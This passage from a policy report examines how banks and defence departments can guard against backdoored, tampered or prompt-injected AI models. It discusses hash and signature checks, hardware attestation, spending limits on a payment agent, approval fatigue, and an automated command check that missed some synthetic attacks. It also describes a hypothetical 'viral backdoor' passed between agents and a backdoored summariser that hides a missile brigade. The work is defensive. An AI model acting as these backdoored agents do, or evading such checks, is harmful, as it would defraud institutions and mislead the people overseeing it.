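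Theft may also be easier to notice than a backdoor. Copying a leading model means moving a very large file out of a data centre, and security staff can watch for that. Planting a backdoor can take only a small edit to the model, such as the Lazarus edit, which changed fewer than ten neurons. An open model has no secret weights to steal, but a bank that runs one still needs to know that nobody has altered its copy.

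Some measures, such as restricting access to storage, help prevent model weights from being copied or replaced. But Banerjee points out that RAND has published a detailed framework for keeping weights secret, and that no equivalent exists for ensuring that nobody has tampered with them.

### Checks before a model runs

The simplest check uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, so a bank can detect changes by comparing the hash of its copy with the one the developer published. A match shows that the two files are identical, but not that the developer's file was safe.

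Checking only the main weights file can miss tampering elsewhere in the model package. Trend Micro's *This Is How Your LLM Gets Compromised* warns that an attacker can leave that file untouched and load a small add-on, called an adapter, that changes the model's behaviour. The check would also miss an altered chat template. The signing format NVIDIA uses for its model catalogue therefore lists a hash for every file in the package, and one digital signature covers the whole list. The bank should also reject any file not on the list.

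A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the files. Google (2025) says the purpose is to let users verify that a model "is exactly the model that was created by the developers". If the developers trained the model on poisoned data, the signature is still valid, and the bank receives a backdoored model. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, acknowledges in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness.

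Anyone who steals the signing key can sign a malicious model, and an insider can alter a model between training and signing. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing once when training ends and again at publication, which would expose a change made in between. Customers should check the signature after downloading the model and ideally again just before loading it. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs its catalogue models, but customers have to set up the check at loading themselves.

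The developer's signature does not cover the compressed copies that many people run, and a volunteer who makes a backdoored copy can still give it a valid signature. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression and check that the result matched. The missing information seems to be the main obstacle, because the researchers reproduced seven of eight files exactly once they supplied two settings that the documentation for four collections had left out. A bank could avoid the problem by compressing the developer's signed files itself. Neither repeating the compression nor doing it in-house would reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

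Unlike a signature, a provenance record describes how a file was made and from what, but an accurate record can still accompany malware. In July 2026, attackers got a project's own release system to publish packages carrying the Miasma malware, so the packages had valid provenance (Prabhu, 2026, *Coordinated AsyncAPI Supply Chain Attack*). For AI models, the hardest part is proving which data a model was trained on. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) finds no efficient way to tie training-data records cryptographically to the finished model. A developer could save a snapshot after every training step, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to require impractical amounts of storage.

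A component inventory lists what an AI system contains. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum contents, including the datasets and each model's producer, version, hash and lineage (the models it was built from). If researchers found a backdoor in a popular base model, a bank with good inventories could quickly find every product built on it, including those bought from other vendors. The inventory would not reveal the backdoor itself, and its entries may be incomplete. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face that found disclosed training datasets for only 14%.

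All these checks are of little use to a bank that rents a model, because the files are on someone else's machines. Hardware attestation is meant to help. A protected area in the processor signs a statement identifying the software it is running. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a design in which that software hashes the weights it has loaded and adds the hash to the statement. The customer can trust the hash without seeing the weights because the software's code is public and can be inspected.

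A customer who relies on a chip's signed statement about what it is running must trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, as *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out. The customer must also trust whoever runs the data centre, because Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, forged such statements using physical access to a server and equipment that cost less than $1,000. A mathematical proof of what the model calculated would remove the need for this trust, but the most efficient system *FlashProve-Next* cites takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to process the prompt.

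Customers also need the supplier's cooperation to use some controls. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, evaluated 50 defences and found that customers acting alone could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider. A defence department might be able to demand attestation in a contract, but a small bank probably could not. A customer that buys through a reseller is worse off, because it normally cannot verify which model answers its requests.

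### Limits on a bank's payment agent

An instruction to the model such as "never pay more than $10,000" is a weak control, because a prompt injection or a backdoor can override it. The limit has to be in ordinary code that the model cannot change.

Take an agent that prepares payments to a bank's 200 approved suppliers from an account holding $20 million. About 100 invoices arrive on an ordinary day, worth $300,000 in total. The agent can prepare a payment every two seconds. At the end of each day, staff compare the payments with the invoices and raise the alarm if they don't match. Under least privilege, the agent has only the access this job requires:

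- It can read invoices, purchase orders and the supplier list, but cannot change them.
- It can put payments of up to $10,000 in a queue. Anything larger goes to an employee for approval.
- It cannot release money. A separate program does that, with its own credentials, after checking the limits.
- It cannot add a supplier or change an account number, which takes two employees.
- It can connect to the invoice store, the purchasing records and the payment queue, and to nothing else.
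- It cannot edit the log. The payment program writes the log to storage that accepts new entries but no changes.

The payment program allows at most $10,000 per payment, $20,000 a day to any one supplier and $500,000 a day in total. The table shows the most the program could wrongly pay out before the end-of-day alarm, excluding payments that an employee approves. The thief owns one approved supplier, Harrow Shipping. The saboteur only wants to cause chaos and will pay anyone.

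| Limits in force | Thief | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $20 million |
| $10,000 per payment only | $20 million | $20 million |
| $500,000 per day only | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Approved suppliers only, $20,000 a day each | $20,000 | $4 million |
| All three | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| All except the limit per payment | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| All except the daily limit | $20,000 | $4 million |
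| All except the supplier limit | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The limit per payment never changes the result. On its own, it would make the agent send 2,000 payments instead of one, which would take 67 minutes. It is still useful because it determines which payments a person sees, and each extra payment gives someone another chance to notice. The supplier limit does most to stop the thief, and the daily limit does most to stop the saboteur. The saboteur's payments would go to genuine suppliers, so the bank could probably recover much of the money.

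These figures assume the alarm works on the first day. If staff took five days to notice, the losses with all three limits would be $100,000 and $2.5 million. Comparing payments with invoices every hour would not help much by itself, because the agent could use the day's $500,000 in 100 seconds. The bank would also need an hourly limit. A limit of $75,000, with an hourly comparison, would cut the saboteur's maximum to $75,000.

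A thief who takes small amounts over a long time might never set off the alarm. Harrow could send in false invoices for $20,000 a day and collect $5 million over 250 working days, and every payment would match an invoice. To prevent this, the payment program should also require a purchase order and a delivery record, entered by different departments. This check takes a few lines of ordinary code, which do not contain the model's backdoor. Harrow would then need someone to forge both records. The check would fail if the bank let the same model enter the orders and deliveries.

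Separate credentials limit the damage if someone steals the agent's password. An intruder could queue payments but not release them or open the bank's loan files, and the bank could cancel that password without stopping other systems. If the agent used an employee's login instead, it would have all of that employee's access, and the bank could not tell from the log which of them had acted.

The list of permitted connections would block any payload that has to contact an attacker's server. It should also cover connections to other agents. Banerjee describes a possible "viral backdoor", in which an agent passes the trigger phrase to others built on the same model, and each of them passes it on.

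These controls make the agent less useful. At month end, when invoices might total $700,000, the bank would have to hold back $200,000 of payments or have someone raise the limit. Isolation also takes work to maintain, because staff have to configure every new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of the security measures they recommend for developers slow work down enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

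### Do people read what they approve?

A common objection to human approval is that people click "yes" without looking. The best evidence for this comes from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers whose coding agent regularly asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

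An automated check, itself an AI system, blocked the dangerous command in 89% of sessions. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so adding a person would have helped very little.

Anthropic was arguing for the automated check as the default in its own product, and the testers had none of their own code at risk. A payments clerk might be more careful. But the finding is consistent with ordinary use, where people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, though most of those requests are probably harmless. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that approval fatigue is real but points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands.

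A determined attacker would look for commands that the check misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built synthetic attacks to defeat the check, and it missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had improved it. At that rate, if the bank stops the agent after one blocked payment, an attacker has a 7% chance of getting the first payment through. If the agent can keep trying, at least one of 50 attempts will succeed about 97% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. The bank should therefore stop the agent the first time a payment is blocked.

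Approved payments need a limit of their own, because an employee may miss many bad ones. In one version of the payment example, payments between $10,000 and $100,000 need an employee's approval but do not count towards the other limits. If the employee caught 13.6% of bad payments, about six would get through on average before the first refusal, and the bank could lose about $640,000. If the employee caught only 5%, an average of 19 would get through, and the bank could lose about $1.9 million. Both losses are larger than the daily limit on payments that nobody approves.

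People push back when a decision seems to matter. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than safety, but they suggest that a bank should ask staff for few approvals and reserve them for substantial decisions. An employee with five large payments to approve in a day has time to check them. The approval screen should show the original invoice and the account number on file, because a compromised agent could write a misleading summary. The bank could also occasionally include a fake payment to measure how many its staff catch.

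### When the harm is a missing fact

Spending limits don't protect against a backdoor in an analyst's tool on a classified network. The tool in the earlier example, which leaves a hostile missile brigade out of its summaries, needs permission only to read reports and write a draft, and the backdoor works within those permissions. No single output is large enough to set off an alarm.

Requiring a source for every statement would help analysts catch false claims but not omissions, such as a brigade missing from the summary. An ordinary program could catch some omissions by searching the day's 400 reports for the names of several hundred important units and listing any that appear in the reports but not in the summary. A two-page summary cannot cover everything, so most of these omissions would be harmless, and analysts would have to keep the list of units short enough to be worth reading. The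 search would also miss a unit that a report described without naming.

Analysts could also read some of the original reports, chosen at random. If three of the 400 mention that the brigade has left its base, reading 20 gives about a 14% chance of seeing at least one. Analysts would have to read about 80 for an even chance, and would lose much of the time the tool saves. Concentrating on reports about the few countries whose movements could start a war would be more efficient.

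Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's output. Two models could summarise the same reports, and an analyst could check the originals wherever the summaries differed. This should work fairly well against a backdoor in one company's model, but less well against ordinary mistakes, which models from different companies often share.

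The same problem arises outside intelligence work. If the bank's model left a lawsuit out of a credit report on Harrow, a payment limit would not help the loan officer, but an automatic search of court records would.

### Updates, rollback and working by hand

A bank that has tested a model will want to keep that exact version until it decides to change. It can do so if it runs the model on its own machines. If it rents the model, it can ask for a fixed version, but the supplier may still change the safeguards around the model or retire it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend having several people approve each new deployment, independently verifying that the running model is the approved one, and logging who approved it and what tests they ran.

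Staged updates limit the harm from a bad version, though a small first stage can be slow to reveal a fault. If a bank gave the new version five of its 100 daily invoices, a fault that affected one invoice in 100 would take 20 days to appear on average. The bank could instead run both versions on all 100 invoices and send only the old version's payments. The fault would then appear after about a day, without causing any wrong payments, but the bank would have to pay to run two models during the test.

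Waiting has its own risk if the update fixes a known flaw. Let $h$ be the daily chance that attackers exploit the flaw, and $f$ the chance that the new version contains a serious fault. If testing finds half of the remaining faults every $\tau$ days, the chance of harm after a delay of $t$ days is roughly

$$R(t) \approx ht + f\,2^{-t/\tau}.$$

Suppose $f$ is 1%, $\tau$ is two days and $h$ is 0.02%. Installing the update immediately carries a 1% risk, waiting eight days carries about 0.22%, and waiting 30 days carries 0.6%. About a week of testing is worthwhile. But if attackers are already using the flaw and $h$ is 1%, waiting eight days raises the risk to about 8%, so the bank should install the update at once. (The formula treats both kinds of harm as equally bad.)

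Testing will not reveal a backdoor set to activate next year, so delaying an update protects against it only if somebody else finds it in the meantime. The bank can reduce both risks during a test by temporarily cutting the agent's daily limit or switching off the affected feature. It can also adjust the length of the test to the type of update. A fix to the software around a model often leaves the weights unchanged and can be installed quickly, but new weights should be tested for longer because they may change any part of the model's behaviour.

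If an update goes wrong, the bank needs to be able to return to the old version. It should keep the old weights, chat template, settings and connected tools together, with their hashes, and practise restoring them. A customer that rents the model can do this only while the supplier still offers the old version. Returning to the old version restores any flaw that the update had fixed, and does not recover payments the bad version has made or remove code it has written. If the log records which version took each action, staff can at least find everything they need to check.

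Rolling back to an older version will not help if that version has the same backdoor or the supplier has withdrawn both versions. The bank can then switch to a model from another supplier, if it has already tested that model on the bank's own invoices and connected it to the payment queue. The replacement should work under the same limits as the first model, because giving an unfamiliar system more access during an emergency would add risk.

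The last resort is to do the work by hand, which requires enough people who still know how. If 100 invoices arrive each day and each takes ten minutes, the work takes nearly 17 hours, slightly more than two people can do in an eight-hour day. A bank with one trained person could process 48 a day and would be 260 behind after five days. A bank could test its readiness by switching the agent off without warning at the end of a month, when invoices pile up, and measuring how many payments go out on time. The test would also show whether staff can decide which payments to make first.

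Armed forces may find this much harder. If one person using Maven can now do strike planning that once took 50, an army that had reassigned the other 49 could not recover its old capacity during a war. Its commanders would need to decide in advance which operations to drop without it. Keeping extra planners trained would be expensive, and they would seem unnecessary most of the time.

### The risk that remains

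| Threat | Most useful controls | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a model after its release | Signature covering every file, checked just before loading | A thief signs with a stolen key, or an insider alters the model before anyone signs it |
| The developer's own release contains a backdoor | Least privilege, payment limits, checks by ordinary code | The model does harm within its limits, or writes a subtle flaw into a program |
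| A rented service runs a different model from the one promised | Hardware attestation, if the supplier offers it | The chip maker or data centre proves untrustworthy |
| A document contains hidden instructions | Lists of allowed payees, actions and connections | The agent misuses an action or payee on the list |
| An intruder steals the agent's credentials | Separate credentials with narrow access | The intruder uses that access until someone cancels it |
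| An intelligence summary omits a fact | Search for important names, a second developer's model, reading a sample of originals | A report describes a unit without naming it, and both models leave it out |
| An update is faulty | Fixed version, parallel testing, practised rollback | The fault appears only later, after the model has done a lot of work |
| A supplier withdraws the model or has an outage | Tested second model, practised manual work | One cause stops both suppliers, and people cannot keep up |

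## What do regulators and defence departments require?

Most current rules hold an institution responsible for the AI it uses and place few duties on the company that trained the model. A bank could therefore have to answer for a backdoor it had no way of finding.

Four questions help to judge each rule. Does it bind the company that supplies the model, or only the institution? Does it give anyone a right to inspect the model? Does it require an exit plan, so that the institution can manage without the supplier? Does it let anyone see how heavily a whole sector depends on one company?

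| Rule | Binds the model's supplier? | Right to inspect? | Exit plan? | View of the whole sector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board's twelve practices (voluntary) | No | Only what the institution can get by contract | Yes, for high-risk uses | No |
| UK regime for critical third parties (in force) | Only if the Treasury designates it | Regulators can demand information and reviews | The supplier must prepare for the end of its service | Partly |
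| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (in force) | Only if EU authorities designate it | Audit rights for critical functions, but no specific right to see weights | Yes, for critical functions | Yes, but only from contracts |
| EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (in force) | Yes | The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model | No | No |
| US guidance on banks' suppliers (not binding) | Not directly | By contract | Yes, for critical activities | Partly |
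| US defence authorization act for 2026 (in force, but contractors' duties depend on further steps) | Through contracts | Depends on the contract | No | Only within the department |

### Voluntary practices for financial institutions

The FSB proposed its twelve practices in June 2026 and published the final version on 15 October. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the final report kept all twelve and added material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. Four of the practices cover how an institution governs AI as a whole, and the other eight cover the life of each system, from choosing a model to monitoring it.

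The FSB cannot force anyone to follow the practices. But the law firm Linklaters points out that supervisors may come to use them to judge whether firms meet their existing obligations, so a large bank would take a risk by ignoring the practices.

The twelfth practice in the FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), advises institutions to write rights of access, audit and information into their contracts with AI suppliers. A bank that still cannot learn enough about a model should test it more, start with low-risk uses or have people watch it more closely. If the risk remains too high, the bank may decide not to use the model. This advice is sensible because it does not depend on an audit that can rule out every backdoor.

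The draft also relies heavily on documents. It recommends model cards, in which a developer describes a model's data, uses and limitations, and certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an outside audit of how a company manages AI. A developer could manage AI well and still release a model that someone had poisoned. The FSB acknowledges that these documents are rarely written with banks in mind and may not explain how to connect a model safely to a bank's systems.

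For high-risk uses, the FSB recommends an exit strategy based on switching to another supplier or doing the work by hand. It also asks each institution to record its own dependence on AI suppliers. Ekrem N, who responded to the consultation as an individual, objected that no single institution can see what the others depend on. If twenty banks used the same fraud model, each could keep a perfect record of its own suppliers without learning that the other nineteen used that model too. The AI Standards Lab's *Response to Consultation* argues that concentration is more than a supply-chain problem, because different companies' models can make correlated errors, which a list of suppliers would miss.

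The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, came closer to addressing shared failure in a letter to G20 finance ministers in August 2026. He asked financial institutions and technology companies to prepare for disruption that hits several firms, or a technology they share, at the same time, according to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. He also stressed the ability to restore systems and data from "bare metal", meaning onto machines with nothing installed, though this would not help against a backdoor in the model itself.

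Bailey warned in a letter that many countries lack safeguards on how companies develop and release advanced models, and called for coordinated action. The letter has no legal force, and the FSB has no authority over AI developers. It has promised only to consider what it can do within its mandate.

### Has anyone designated an AI developer as critical?

The EU's first list, in November 2025, and the UK's first designations, in July 2026, both included cloud companies that host AI models and develop some of their own, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

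In Britain, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names the first four: the British or European arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, which supervises banks) and the FCA can now set rules for them directly. The companies must test themselves against severe scenarios, report incidents to regulators and affected firms, and assess their own compliance, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Regulators can also require an outside expert's review.

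This oversight covers only the systemic services that the four provide to finance. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the regulators can examine whether AWS could recover from an outage. The designation gives them no direct authority over how Anthropic trains Claude or who at Anthropic can change its weights, so they could miss a backdoor in the model even if they oversee AWS thoroughly.

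The Treasury could designate an AI developer under the Critical Third Parties regime without a new law. While the regime was still a proposal, the FCA said it was broad enough to cover "the systemic use of a common AI model", the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended designating the AI and cloud companies that are critical to finance. The committee welcomed the first four designations but said the government might later need to add specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026).

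There is a reasonable case for waiting to designate a model's developer. In the 2024 survey of UK firms, highly material uses of foundation models made up only about 2% of all reported AI uses, so a model's failure might not yet have threatened the financial system. But designation is slow. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains that the rules apply to a company only once the Treasury designates it, and the first designations came eighteen months after the rules took effect on 1 January 2025. If the Treasury waits until banks clearly depend on one model, the banks may have to rely on it for a long time before its developer is supervised.

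The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. One of its two layers binds financial institutions, which must keep a register of their contracts for technology services. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the institution and its regulators rights of access, inspection and audit, and the institution must have an exit strategy. An EU bank therefore has a legal duty to do much of what the FSB only recommends. But DORA covers technology services in general and does not specify that an auditor may examine a model's weights or training data, so a bank would have to negotiate that access.

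The other layer covers suppliers that the three European Supervisory Authorities designate as critical. The authorities began with the institutions' registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Using these registers gives EU authorities a much better view of the whole sector than separate records inside each bank would. The first list contained 19 companies, including cloud, data centre and network providers and suppliers of specialised financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). DORA requires the authorities to update the list every year.

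EU overseers can inspect a designated supplier's premises. If it refuses to cooperate, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. They can recommend that it fix a weakness, but they cannot order it to. If it ignores the recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, make financial institutions suspend or end their use of the service. Regulators would have to do this gradually, so that banks did not all drop the supplier on the same day.

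Staffing is another limit. The European authorities planned to start with about 30 supervisors, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. That is fewer than two for each company on the first list, though national authorities also contribute staff. Suppliers that are not on the list can volunteer for oversight, as an AI developer could do to reassure banks.

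The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving a public authority a right to inspect the model itself. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office can evaluate these models and request access to them, including their source code. Banks have no such right, and the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The AI Office could therefore examine a commercial model that shares its base with a military version, but not a system that only an army uses.

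### How the United States supervises banks' suppliers

US banks work mainly under guidance. In 2023 the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued joint guidance on outside suppliers, covering the relationship from planning to termination. It advises banks to consider audit rights when negotiating contracts and to plan for the end of a critical service. The guidance does not have the force of law, but examiners can criticise a bank for unsafe practices. Guidance on model risk from 2011 had already advised banks to plan for a vendor's model becoming unavailable.

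Under the Bank Service Company Act, US regulators can also examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. They don't have to designate the company first. This power could reach an AI company that processes a bank's data, but it would be harder to use against a developer whose model a bank had simply downloaded.

Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI. This would let banks and examiners concentrate on uses that could do serious harm. But a bank could easily misjudge which uses those are. It might rate a coding assistant as low-risk because it doesn't approve loans or move money, even though a backdoored assistant could write a flaw into the software that does those things.

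### Objections from the industry

Trade bodies wanted to keep the flexibility of the FSB's draft. UK Finance (2026), which represents British banks, broadly supported the draft and said its comments were not proposals for additional requirements. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) argued that the practices and their case studies should not become prescriptive rules. It also welcomed the FSB's recognition that avoiding AI has risks too. A bank that rejected AI fraud screening because of a possible backdoor might well lose more money to ordinary fraud.

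The International Capital Market Association (ICMA, 2026) warned that prices for models and computing power could spiral and that institutions would struggle to budget for them. This is partly an argument for exit plans, since a bank that can leave a supplier can better resist a price increase. But keeping a second model ready also costs money, and a small bank might reasonably prefer to fall back on manual work.

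In response to the demand for flexibility, the final FSB report keeps the practices voluntary and lets institutions adapt them to their size and risks. To limit duplication, the draft had already told institutions to build on existing guidance about suppliers. It also suggested pooled audits, in which several institutions share an auditor. Twenty banks could commission one audit instead of twenty, and would have more power to demand access to the model. But if the auditor missed a backdoor, all twenty would rely on the same mistaken report.

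In Britain, a bank must still manage the risks from a supplier that the regulators oversee, such as AWS, so both may examine the same company. The government defends its approach as "targeted and proportionate" and says it leaves the supplier's wider operations alone. Some overlap is justified, because the regulators check whether AWS can recover from a failure, while the bank also needs to know whether it could operate without AWS.

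The objections about cost and prescription are strongest against new duties for banks. Requiring a developer to show its training records to one independent auditor would spare each bank from asking separately, though the developer might pass on the cost. The requirement would also help small banks, which are unlikely to secure that access themselves.

### Defence departments rely on contracts

The US National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law in December 2025, orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. Section 1513 covers a model's weights, source code and the data used to develop it. The framework must address data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats, and is aimed at companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. As written, the section covers how a supplier makes its model in more depth than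 any of the banking rules do.

The order to write the framework is in force, but contractors have no new duties under it until the Pentagon writes them into its procurement rules or particular contracts. Congress asked for a progress report by 16 June 2026. Section 1513 covers security but does not require an exit plan. A supplier could meet every security standard and still withdraw its model, or lose the department's trust as Anthropic did. The laws the department used against Anthropic allow it to exclude a supplier but do not help it find a replacement.

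The same act requires the department to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. The ban applies to the product, so it covers even an open model that someone downloaded without a contract. It would be harder to enforce against a product built on DeepSeek's weights and sold under another name, unless the seller disclosed where the weights came from.

Cyber agencies from eight countries signed guidance on AI supply chains, but it is only advice, so a supplier can ignore it unless a customer writes it into a contract. Doing so may be the quickest way for a defence department to apply the guidance, since changing a contract is easier than passing a law.

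Britain's Ministry of Defence published an internal directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), in November 2024. It covers AI projects throughout their life and makes senior officers responsible for how their parts of the ministry use AI. The directive binds the ministry's staff but affects suppliers only through contracts, so the ministry can inspect a supplier's model only as far as the supplier agrees. A large developer with many commercial customers might give up a military contract rather than hand over its training data.

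### What the rules miss

Open models fit badly into rules built around contracts. If a bank downloads a model, it has no supplier to audit and no service agreement to end, and the model may not appear in DORA's register of contracts. In its draft, the FSB recognises that open models need different checks, but an institution still has to find out for itself who made or altered its copy.

Regulators also cannot easily count how many banks have the same model files, but they could ask each bank to report the hash of every model it runs for important work. The G7's voluntary list of minimum contents for AI inventories already includes hashes, so regulators would mostly be collecting records that a well-run bank should keep anyway. Compressed or retrained copies have different hashes, so banks would also have to report the original model behind any such copy.

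Indirect use is harder to track. The consultancy Sia Partners asked the FSB for more clarity about AI features that a vendor adds to a tool after the bank has approved it. Some large banks already check vendors' release notes for such features, according to the FSB's draft. This works only if the vendor mentions them. DORA's registers also cover important subcontractors behind critical services, so they could reveal who developed a model inside another company's product. But if a bank had classed the product as unimportant before the vendor added AI, the developer might never appear in the register.

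None of these rules gives one body a view of both finance and defence. Financial regulators can ask banks about their suppliers, and a defence department can examine its own contracts, but neither has to compare its records with the other's. Suppose a British regulator learned that five banks used a base model with a suspected backdoor. It could tell the National Cyber Security Centre, which might warn the Ministry of Defence, but none of the financial rules described here would require the regulator to report it. The regulator also might not know that the ministry used a version of the same model.

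Secrecy makes this hard to fix. A defence department will not want to tell a bank regulator which model supports its intelligence analysts, and a full list of shared dependencies would be very useful to an attacker. A small group with security clearance could hold both sides' records and alert each side only to faults that affected it. That group would need to know which base model each product came from, and many institutions cannot yet find this out for their own systems.
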